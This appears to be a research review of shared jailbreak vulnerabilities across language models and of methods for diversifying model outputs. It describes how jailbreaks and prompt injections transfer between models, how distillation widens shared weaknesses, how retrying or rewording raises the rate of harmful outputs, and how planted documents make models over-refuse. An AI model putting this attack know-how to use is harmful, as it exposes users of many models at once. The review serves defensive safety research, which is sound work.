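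Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects its owner against a random breakdown, but a hundred computers with the same flaw are no safer than one against an attack that can reach them all. Defending against that attack takes a different kind of computer. Similarly, keeping a second language model as a backup protects a company against an outage, but it protects against an attack only if the attack doesn't work on both models.

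A monoculture can also do harm without an attacker. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed a case where two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that both firms would choose them, even though the firms would hire better people overall if neither did.

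Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three applicants, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise, while an algorithm's ranking is correct 53% of the time and random otherwise. If both firms use the algorithm, their hires are worth an average total of 2.53. If each uses its own ranking, the total is 2.54, because the second firm makes a fresh assessment instead of taking the next name on a list that may be wrong. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one chooses.

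The loss in this example is tiny, and an algorithm that was correct 60% of the time would raise the total to 2.60. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Neither result covers a deliberate attack, which would exploit the cases where the shared algorithm fails.

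### Similar answers, different weaknesses

Models that answer ordinary requests similarly can have different weaknesses. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) trained a Llama 2 base model to imitate the answers of Llama 2's preference-tuned chat version. On five sets of harmful requests, the chat version gave no harmful answers and the imitator gave them only 0.2% of the time on average. But when the researchers attacked each model directly, they broke the imitator sooner and more often.

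Models from different developers often make the same errors on benchmarks, but this agreement doesn't measure how vulnerable they are to the same attacks. The average rate at which attacks transfer between models isn't enough to measure this either. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the attack that transferred best succeeded against other models about 43% of the time.

Suppose an attack breaks each of six models on 43% of requests. It breaks all six on 0.6% of requests (0.43⁶) if the models fail independently, but on 43% if they always fail on the same requests. The average transfer rate is the same in both cases, but shared failures are far more useful to someone who wants to reach every model's users.

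### How many attacks does it take?

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a measure that captures this difference. For a given request, systemic adversarial robustness is

(fewest distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of the models) / (number of models in the pool).

An input breaks a model if it makes the model give an unsafe answer. A low value of the measure means a few inputs are enough to break the whole pool, and a value of 1 means the attacker needs as many inputs as there are models. The measure is also 1 if no collection of inputs can break the chosen share of models.

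Suppose a pool has six models, A to F, and only three inputs have any effect:

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

An attacker needs only input 1 to break four of the six models, so the measure is 1/6, or about 0.17. Breaking all six takes inputs 2 and 3, so the measure is 2/6, or about 0.33. If each model in another pool had a single weakness that no other model had, breaking all six would take six inputs, and the measure would be 1. An attacker can break every model in both pools, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal this difference.

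Finding the smallest collection of inputs is a version of the set-cover problem, which takes too long to solve exactly when there are many possible inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. In the example, this method would start with input 1 and then need both other inputs to break E and F, so it would use three inputs when two are enough.

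This kind of overcount has a proven limit. If each search finds the input that breaks the most remaining models, the number of inputs is at most 1 + ln n times the minimum needed to break all n models, or about 2.8 times for six models. Real searches also miss inputs, and there is no general limit on that error. The results are therefore upper estimates that depend on the attack method.

### What happened after distillation

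Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured two pools of language models before and after fine-tuning them on answers from the same teachers, first DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus. The table shows the number of inputs needed per harmful request, averaged over 100 requests.

| Pool | Models to break | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
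| Six models | 5 of 6 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| Eight models | All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | 6 of 8 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |

The number fell at every step, but the teacher with the larger effect varied by pool. In a third pool, made up of ten small models, the new measure, systemic robustness, fell by 15.0% after distillation on DeepSeek-R1. Individual robustness, the share of attacks that a model withstands on its own, fell by 5.3%.

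The treatment in all three pools was distillation by supervised fine-tuning. None of these results shows what preference tuning would do.

They also don't show that every lost point of robustness came from a newly shared weakness. If the search can't break enough models on a request, that request counts as needing one input per model. Suppose one input breaks five of six models and nothing breaks the sixth. The count for breaking all six is then 6. If distillation makes the sixth model vulnerable to a different input that breaks only that model, the count drops to 2, even though the models share no more weaknesses than before.

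Another problem with the six-model pool is that it started with base models that had no safety training. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer because it is bad at following instructions, so distillation could make it easier to "break" simply by teaching it to answer questions. The eight-model pool is better evidence because its models came from five developers and had already gone through post-training. The number of inputs needed to break six of the eight still fell by 31% after the first round of distillation, though this measure allows for two models that the search could not break.

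An experiment with 20 small image classifiers, trained to recognise handwritten digits, separates the two effects more clearly. The researchers trained all 20 further on images labelled by a single teacher. Afterwards, breaking 85% of the classifiers took substantially fewer inputs, but attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. The classifiers' weaknesses had become more alike without becoming noticeably more common. However, the classifiers shared both the new training images and the teacher's labels, and either could have contributed to this change.

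Results from other digit classifiers give some support to the old advice to use a variety of models. A pool that mixed several network designs was harder to break with a few small changes to an image than pools with a single design, even when the models in those pools differed in training data and settings.

### Why attacks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between models that process text in similar ways. They gave 10,329 hostile inputs to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers to each.

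They measured similarity between models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states in each model. They then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped, the same way Churilov compared lists of invented package names.

In pairs of very similar models, the attacks strongest against one were reliably the ones that worked on the other. Attacks also transferred at a high rate between some pairs with low similarity, so similar processing can't be the only cause of transfer.

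Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike by fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They added the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 matching neighbours in every 100. In all three pairs, attacks that worked on the student became more successful against the teacher. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so training on ordinary answers can be enough to increase transfer.

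The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. If so, much of the shared weakness could come from pretraining on similar data. However, post-training also changes these representations. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to alter them and did not test whether preference tuning would make representations more similar across models from different developers.

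*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that gave a similar explanation for image classifiers, where attacks transferred because different classifiers tended to learn the same fragile features.

A fine-tuned model can also inherit weaknesses from the model it was built on. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that inputs that broke a released model transferred better to models fine-tuned from it than inputs made on unrelated models did. An attacker who knows which open model a company started from can therefore prepare attacks without using the company's version. The paper calls the starting models "pretrained", but they had already received safety training, so the result does not compare base models with tuned ones.

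### Where transfer fails

In 2024, Meade and colleagues compared 13 open models and found that attacks transferred much less reliably than earlier work had suggested. Six of the models had received safety training by RLHF or DPO. Attacks developed on models without such training worked on some other models without it, but their average effect on three of the preference-tuned models was zero. Attacks failed to transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

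This is the closest available comparison of preference-tuned models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning, and it goes against the idea that preference tuning makes shared attacks easier. But the models' developers also used different data and may have put different amounts of work into safety. One model without preference-based safety training, OpenChat-3.5, also resisted most transferred attacks. Meade and colleagues tested only one attack method, and the models are now old.

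Attacks may also transfer poorly to a model because the model is hard to break. The researchers often failed to break the preference-tuned models even when they attacked them directly. This is good evidence that these models resisted that method, but it is little evidence about whether their remaining weaknesses were the same.

Safety training can make an attack's transfer between two models depend on which one it was developed against. *SoK* notes that an input developed against a well-defended model may fail on that model but succeed on one with weaker safeguards. An attacker with access to a well-defended model could therefore use it to prepare attacks on less protected ones.

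Whether an attack transfers also depends on its type. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks through a model's input can transfer to other models where attacks on its internal representations fail. The failure of representation attacks does little to protect users of closed models, since outsiders can normally reach those models only through the input. According to the paper, attackers can develop inputs on powerful open models and then use the same inputs on closed ones.

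Jailbreaks are difficult to compare before and after preference tuning because a base model has not learned to refuse harmful requests, so an attack has no refusal to overcome. Training several models to refuse gives attackers a new behaviour to target in all of them, but it does not make the models less safe than before. A fair comparison must either use a task that the models can do at both stages or start from models that supervised fine-tuning has already taught to refuse.

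### When models refuse for the same reasons

The closest evidence that alignment training creates a shared weakness comes from attacks that make models refuse too much. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text planted among the documents a model consults can make it refuse harmless questions, and the same text often works on several models. Agreement among nine models from six families on which cases ended in refusal was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this overlap to the models having similar criteria for what is too risky to answer.

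Preference tuning is a plausible source of such criteria, because developers use it to teach models when to refuse. But all nine models were finished assistants, so the study can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. The criteria may also come from similar safety policies at different developers, or from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers.

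Some of the overlap may come from how convincing the planted texts are, rather than from a flaw in safety training. Any model that reads well could be more likely to act on a more convincing text. Li and colleagues found that the words and short phrases in each case predicted a model's refusals less accurately than the other models' behaviour did. Vocabulary alone therefore probably doesn't explain the overlap, but counting words and phrases doesn't measure how convincing a text is.

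A better test would give the same planted texts to several developers' models after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning. The comparison would have to correct for refusal rates, because refusals overlap more when every model refuses more often. If the different developers' models still agreed more after preference tuning, but not after an equal amount of further supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

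## Can variety be restored, and what does it cost in helpfulness?

Researchers have several ways to make a tuned model's answers more varied, some applied to the finished model and others during training. On creative tasks, these methods often make the average answer only slightly worse, and sometimes they improve it. Most of the tests measured variety among good answers, so they are weak evidence on whether these methods would stop a model from repeating its mistakes.

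### Why the cost depends on the measure

Suppose a narrow model always solves problem 1 and never solves problem 2, while a varied model solves each on 40% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the narrow model scores 50% and the varied one averages 40%. With ten attempts per problem, the narrow model still solves only problem 1, but the varied one has a 99.4% chance per problem of solving it at least once. The narrow model is therefore better for someone who reads a single answer, but the varied one is much better for someone who can check ten, for example by running code against tests.

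Average ratings don't measure variety across answers, because a judge who sees one answer at a time can't tell that everyone else got the same one. Instruction following is a separate matter, since a pleasant and original answer can still ignore what the user asked for.

How much helpfulness a model loses by varying its answers also depends on how many right answers a question has. Australia has one capital, so a model that names different cities when asked for it must sometimes be wrong, and it can only vary its wording or reasoning without harm. A request for a joke about coffee has thousands of good answers, so a model can vary its jokes a lot without getting worse.

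### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to restore variety where developers allow it, but it spoils long answers because the small risk of a nonsensical token at each step adds up. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one sensible token has 99.9% of the probability at each step, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the rest equally. A 50-token answer then has a 5% chance of containing any nonsense. At a temperature of 1.4, the nonsensical tokens' share rises to 9% at each step, and the chance of any nonsense in the answer rises to 99%.

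Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling can limit the nonsense a model produces at high temperatures. Slocum and colleagues found that a preference-tuned model produced almost nothing but nonsense at temperatures above about 1.5. With a rule called min-p, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, they could raise the temperature to as high as 4.

### Asking for several answers at once

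In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each and then picks one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model told the same joke about a mug all five times they asked for a joke about coffee. When they added "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the request, the model gave five different jokes, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. A program can draw one joke in proportion to these numbers, which add up to 0.62, so the first joke has a 29% chance of being picked.

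The model told the mug joke every time it was asked directly, but the joke is not on the list, so the stated probabilities don't describe how the model would answer the original request. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model still gives its most typical reply, but when the request is for a distribution of jokes, that reply contains a range of them. If the list is the same on every run, someone guessing which joke was chosen can still be right 29% of the time.

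Zhang and colleagues report that diversity in creative writing rose 1.6 to 2.1 times. Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. On their embedding-based scale, direct requests for jokes scored 30.0, a plain request for five jokes scored 58.8, and a request that also asked for probabilities scored 62.5. For poems, the three scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. People who compared pairs of outputs also found those requested with probabilities more varied, though for jokes they saw little difference from a plain list.

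The effect on quality varied with the model and the exact prompt. The basic version lowered the quality score given by a judge model by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 points for two larger ones. Asking the models to reason first barely changed the score for the smaller models and raised it by 1.6 points for the larger ones. The method also makes the model write five answers when the user may need only one.

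Zhang and colleagues repeated the poem test at each training stage of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. With direct requests, diversity fell from 20.8 after SFT to 10.8 after DPO, compared with 45.4 for the base model. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout. Preference tuning therefore made many alternatives unlikely under a direct request without removing them from the model.

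#### Accuracy and safety

For questions with many right answers, such as naming an American state, the researchers drew 100 answers per question. The share of known right answers that appeared at least once rose from 10% to 67%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. A plain list had nearly the same effect on both figures.

On 300 factual questions, each with one right answer, the model used verbalized sampling, listing five answers and rating how likely each was. The top-rated answer was correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a direct request. At least one of the five was correct on 44.8% of questions, compared with 43.0% for five separate direct requests. These averages imply that when the top-rated or first direct answer was wrong, the other four included the right one about 18% of the time with verbalized sampling and 17% without it, so listing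 alternatives was hardly better than asking again.

The models refused 97.5% of harmful requests with verbalized sampling and 98.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between models. The tests used 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Gains in measured variety may not mean more distinct ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' re-evaluation of the *Artificial Hivemind* results, rewording requests raised measured variety without significantly adding distinct ideas.

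### Combining two models

Another approach uses both a base model and a tuned model to produce an answer, because base models vary more and tuned models follow instructions better. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) cites one such method and describes it as a trade-off between diversity and instruction following.

The formula for the ideal tuned model shows what a mixture could achieve. Suppose a program gives each answer a probability proportional to

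π_ref(y)^(1−w) × π*(y)^w,

where π* is the tuned model, π_ref is its reference model and w is the weight on the tuned model. Since π* is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), the mixture is proportional to π_ref × exp(w × r/β). This is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of β/w. With equal weights, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.2, and the answer that 60% of raters prefer drops from 98% to 88% of replies. The mixture thus has the same effect as a stronger penalty, but a user can adjust it without retraining.

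In practice, a program would have to combine the models token by token, which only approximates this result. If the second model is a base model instead of the reference model, it can also introduce off-topic or poorly written text.

### Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. Training maximises

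average reward + α × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref(y).

The last term is the cross-entropy penalty, written here with its sign reversed. The ideal result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α),

and for two answers this gives

odds of A after tuning = (odds of A in the reference model)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α),

where p is the share of raters who prefer A. Setting α equal to β recovers ordinary RLHF and DPO.

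If 60% of raters prefer A and the reference model gives both answers equally often, raising α from 0.1 to 1 in Soft Preference Learning lowers A's share from 98% to 60%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 in ordinary training does the same. The methods differ when the reference model favours one answer. If it gives B a hundred times as often as A, ordinary training gives A 37% of the time at a β of 0.1 but only 1.5% at a β of 1, because the stronger penalty also keeps the model closer to the reference model. Soft Preference Learning with an α of 1 and a β of 0.1 gives A 49% of the time.

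The ideal result is equivalent to the DPO model with its temperature raised to α/β, except that this temperature acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. The most preferred answer stays the most likely one, which Slocum and colleagues see as an advantage. But if that answer is wrong, it also remains an attacker's best guess, although that guess succeeds less often.

Nonsense can become common even if the order of answers is preserved. At an α of 1 and a β of 0.1, an answer that the reference model made a million times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely if their rewards are equal, and nonsensical answers vastly outnumber sensible ones. In the simplified temperature example, where each token's probabilities ignore the earlier tokens, the two kinds of temperature would do exactly the same damage. However, the trained models' text never became mostly nonsensical,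 even at an α/β of 11, perhaps because training had not reached the ideal result.

#### What the tests found

Slocum and colleagues trained a chat version of Mistral-7B and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and it beat every rule for discarding unlikely tokens in six of them. Quality still dropped as α rose, and the best settings fell well short of reproducing the raters' split.

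On mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. But on the hardest group of school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

The calibration test bears more directly on errors. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, two multiple-choice tests, DPO left the model less calibrated than after SFT. Raising α/β reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to below the SFT model's. The model still gave about as many wrong answers, but with less confidence. Slocum and colleagues note that adjusting ordinary temperature also works well on such questions, where the answer is a single letter, so this test does not show that raising α/β is better than adjusting temperature.

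### Choosing rare but good answers as examples

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes how the preferred and rejected examples are chosen. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO uses the highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the new method instead chooses the most unusual answer that scores at least 7 as the preferred example, and the most common answer that scores 3 or less as the rejected one. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the group, or because another model judges it so.

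This procedure could directly reduce repeated mistakes, since it trains the model to avoid answers that are both common and bad. But it depends on the reward model giving bad answers low scores. If a rare wrong answer gets a high score, the procedure will select it as an example for the model to imitate.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent people. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. About 4,550 of its 10,000 answers were in the required format, with roughly 1,390 different first names. Ordinary DPO, using samples generated during training, made the format almost perfect but reduced the number of different names to about 1,160. The new method kept the format right 99.8% of the time and produced about 5,190 different names. It improved both variety and instruction-following, helped by extra training pairs that contrasted valid and invalid formats.

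In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With a 30% threshold, diversity was 74.6% higher than with DPO and the reward model's score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the most common word appeared 11 times in 16 lists from the DPO model and 5 times in 16 lists from the new model, so a single guess at a word in the list would succeed much less often with the new model.

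The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the words into full paragraphs. Those stories contained only 15% more distinct words than stories from the DPO model's lists, and their quality score was 2.3% lower. A wider threshold increased variety further but also reduced quality more.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose DARLING, which changes the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is

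quality × share of the other answers that differ from it.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem. Two are correct and use the same method, the third is correct and uses a different method, and the fourth is wrong. Each solution's reward is its quality multiplied by the fraction of the other solutions it differs from. The first two each differ from two of the other three, so they get 2/3. The third differs from all three, so it gets 1. The fourth has a quality of 0, so it gets 0 however unusual it is, and the model can't earn a reward just by being different.

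The study compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 10,000 prompts. One test counted the distinct answers to open-ended requests. Another used GPT-4o to measure how often each model's answers beat those of a comparison model.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% |
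| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DARLING kept the starting model's variety and had the highest win rate. However, much of its quality advantage over GRPO came from not dividing rewards by their spread within the group, a standard GRPO step that magnifies small, noisy differences. Removing that step from ordinary GRPO raised the win rate to 52.6%, more than halfway to DARLING's result. The number of distinct answers rose only to 2.28, so DARLING's extra variety came mainly from the diversity reward.

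On a set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO. The margins of error overlap, but this is a hint that DARLING may help with creative tasks while hurting performance on demanding practical ones.

One of the paper's examples also shows a loss of helpfulness that a win rate can miss. A user asked for just one suggestion of where to look first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it gave a long justification each time, despite the user's request.

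In competition mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after GRPO, and 61.0% with 128 attempts per problem, compared with 53.4%. When the researchers rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%. The model often earned that reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

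### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, a policy trained with inverse probability scaling is stable if it gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good outcomes therefore end up equally likely, even if the policy strongly favored one at the start.

If a model is trained to give answers in proportion to their reward, the loss in helpfulness depends on how much reward mediocre answers receive. The model never gives wrong answers if their reward is zero. But if one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and nine mediocre ones have 0.2 each, the mediocre answers account for 1.8 of the 2.8 total, so the model gives one of them 64% of the time. A KL penalty would change these shares.

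Sinha and colleagues tested language models on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some data. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% on causal diagrams, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. The results for causal diagrams ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the settings.

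The method also needs a way to recognise when two answers are the same outcome. If every answer in a group is worded differently and counts as its own outcome, the scaling raises all the rewards by the same factor and doesn't change their relative sizes. For ordinary conversation, the method would need something like DARLING's classifier. Sinha and colleagues did not test the method on preference-tuned chat, and they note that it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning methods in which a second network estimates the value of each step.

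### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues found that larger pretrained base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. They attribute the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model how to answer and also which subjects the training examples happen to cover.

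Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates these lessons. During pretraining, short tags come before each passage and describe its topic, setting, characters and so on. During SFT, the model sees a prompt, tags and an answer, but it learns only from the answer. When someone uses the finished model, it first writes its own tags and then an answer to match. In symbols, the goal is

P(y | x) = Σ P_pre(z | x) × P_post(y | x, z),

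where x is the prompt, y the answer and z the tags. The choice of subject comes from pretraining and the way of writing about it comes from post-training.

In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the diversity score for stories from 8.56 to 6.88. The new method reached 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss. Much of this gain disappeared when the researchers left the tags out of pretraining or stopped the finished model from writing them.

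The new model averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. It was less accurate on seven of the nine, but a gain of 8.3 points on one of the others kept the averages close. On school mathematics it scored 36.4%, compared with 35.4%.

A developer would have to repeat at least some pretraining to apply this method to a finished model. The experiments also stopped at SFT, so it is unknown whether the variety would survive preference tuning. Ordinary SFT is a simpler option for a developer with thousands of human answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, SFT on enough of these answers brought models close to the human level of variety.

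### How the methods compare

The results in the table have different baselines and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it requires | Effect on variety | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A setting the developer may not offer | Rises | Text breaks down above about 1.5 without a rule for discarding tokens |
| Verbalized sampling | A different prompt | 1.6 to 2.1 times as high in creative writing | Judge's score 2.7 to 4.3 points lower in the basic version |
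| Combining with the reference model | Access to both models | In theory, like a larger β | In theory, like a larger β |
| Soft Preference Learning | New preference tuning | Higher than with temperature at the same quality | Falls as α rises; worse than DPO on easier mathematics |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | New preference tuning | 74.6% higher than DPO for story words | Reward score 6.4% lower |
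| DARLING | New reinforcement learning and a classifier | 5.49 distinct answers, against 2.08 for GRPO | Win rate 6.5 points higher; possibly lower on hard prompts |
| Inverse probability scaling | New reinforcement learning and countable outcomes | 44% to 90% of valid solutions found, against 10% to 32% for GRPO | Depends on the reward for mediocre answers |
| Annotation-anchored training | New pretraining and SFT | About 85% of the lost variety kept | Average accuracy about the same |

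Restoring variety therefore need not make a model less helpful on tasks with many good answers. Users who need a single correct answer have less to gain. DPO was the better choice for easier mathematics problems, and verbalized sampling hardly helped models find missing facts. DARLING improved accuracy on single attempts, but it rewarded variety among correct solutions, and that variety may have helped mainly by letting the model explore more solutions during training.

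### Were any of them tested on repeated errors?

None of these experiments tested whether models from different developers would share fewer mistakes or counted how often a model repeated the same genuine mistake. The tests of Diverse Preference Optimization and annotation-anchored training measured only creative variety and general quality. A few other results address shared or repeated mistakes more directly.

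Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write convincing but wrong solutions to 50 school mathematics problems. With direct requests, only 34% of its solutions were wrong, and those were mostly the same. With verbalized sampling, 74% were wrong, and the share that were wrong in a new way rose from 18% to 50%. The method can therefore diversify errors that a user asks for. It may not diversify errors a model makes while trying to answer correctly, because the model may have no alternative answers.

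They also had models roll an imaginary die 600 times. With direct requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a four about half the time, and verbalized sampling made the totals for the six numbers nearly even. Rolls can still follow a pattern when their totals are even, as the results for plain lists of five rolls suggest. Across 120 lists, four of the numbers came up exactly 120 times each, another came up 117 times and the last only 3 times. Nearly every list almost certainly contained the same five numbers, so someone who saw one list could predict most of the numbers in the next.

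The mathematics results for DARLING are the best evidence that a training method can reduce persistent failure. The 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts on about 47% of the problems after GRPO, and on 39% after DARLING. On the hardest of the four competitions, GRPO did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, while DARLING raised it from 27% to 39%. But a model that fails every attempt may still give different wrong answers. Li and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem, enough to measure how often the wrong ones matched, but they report only how often the answers were right.

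## Would more varied answers make a system safer?

More varied answers protect people from an attacker who has to guess in advance what a model will say, but they help an attacker who can repeat a request until a rare bad answer appears. Checks outside the model, such as looking up a package before installing it, are often a better defence because they don't depend on how varied the model's answers are.

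### Guessing in advance or trying again

An attacker who registers a false web address has to choose it before the victim asks the model a question. If the victim asks only once, the attack works only if the model happens to give that address. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a model can send the same request many times, and any harmful answer will do. If each answer has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one in n independent tries is

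1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a q of 1%, this is 63% after 100 tries and over 99.99% after 1,000.

An attacker's chance of guessing a bad answer in advance depends on the probability of the most likely one, while the chance of getting one by retrying depends on the total probability of all bad answers. Suppose a narrow model gives one false address in 10% of its replies, and a varied model gives each of ten false addresses in 1% of its replies. An attacker who registers one address reaches 10% of the narrow model's users but only 1% of the varied model's. Someone who can retry is just as likely to get a false address from either model. Variety also stops protecting against guessing if the attacker can afford to register all ten addresses.

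Variety does more harm when it makes harmful answers possible on requests that were previously safe. Suppose a narrow model always answers one of 100 dangerous requests and always refuses the other 99, while a varied model answers each of the 100 requests 1% of the time. If someone tries every request once, either model gives one harmful answer on average. If they try every request 100 times, the narrow model still answers only one of the requests, but the varied model answers about 63 of them at least once.

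Sampling repeatedly can also help a careful user. If a model gives an invented package name half the time and a real one otherwise, three samples disagree 75% of the time, which is a warning. If it gives the invented name 95% of the time, three samples disagree only 14% of the time.

### What retrying achieves in practice

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five models with safety training. They collected one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 random samples at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

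| Model | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding would stop someone who only repeats the same request, because the answer never changes. But Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker could vary the request instead.

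The figures in the last column may be too high because a judge model labeled which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

Many users can produce the same effect without anyone retrying on purpose. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can pass a small test and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests. They could forecast such behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

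Retries are not always independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 86% of attacks would have succeeded by the tenth. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, while others succeeded within a few attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

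### Fewer invented names, but fixed ones

Less variety can mean fewer errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Djire, Barr and colleagues asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist, compared with 19.3% with greedy decoding.

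In the published results, greedy decoding lowered the share of invented names in 16 of 32 combinations of model and language, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 9. Eight of the unchanged results come from two models whose figures for greedy decoding and random sampling match to one decimal place in all four languages. Random sampling would be unlikely to produce such a match, so the table may contain an error.

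Greedy decoding also gave identical results in all three runs of the experiment. An attacker who sends a prompt once therefore knows which invented names everyone else will get from the same model and prompt, so a model that makes fewer errors could still be easier to exploit.

If an attacker could register half of the invented names that users will receive under ordinary sampling, about 12.4% of the packages named would lead to the attacker. Half is roughly how often a single rerun reproduced an invented name in the 2024 tests by Spracklen and colleagues. With greedy decoding, the attacker could register every invented name, and the share would rise to 19.3%. Greedy decoding would be safer only if the attacker could register more than 78% of the invented names under ordinary sampling. The comparison assumes that users send the same prompts as the attacker, and differences in wording would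 lower both the 12.4% and the 19.3%.

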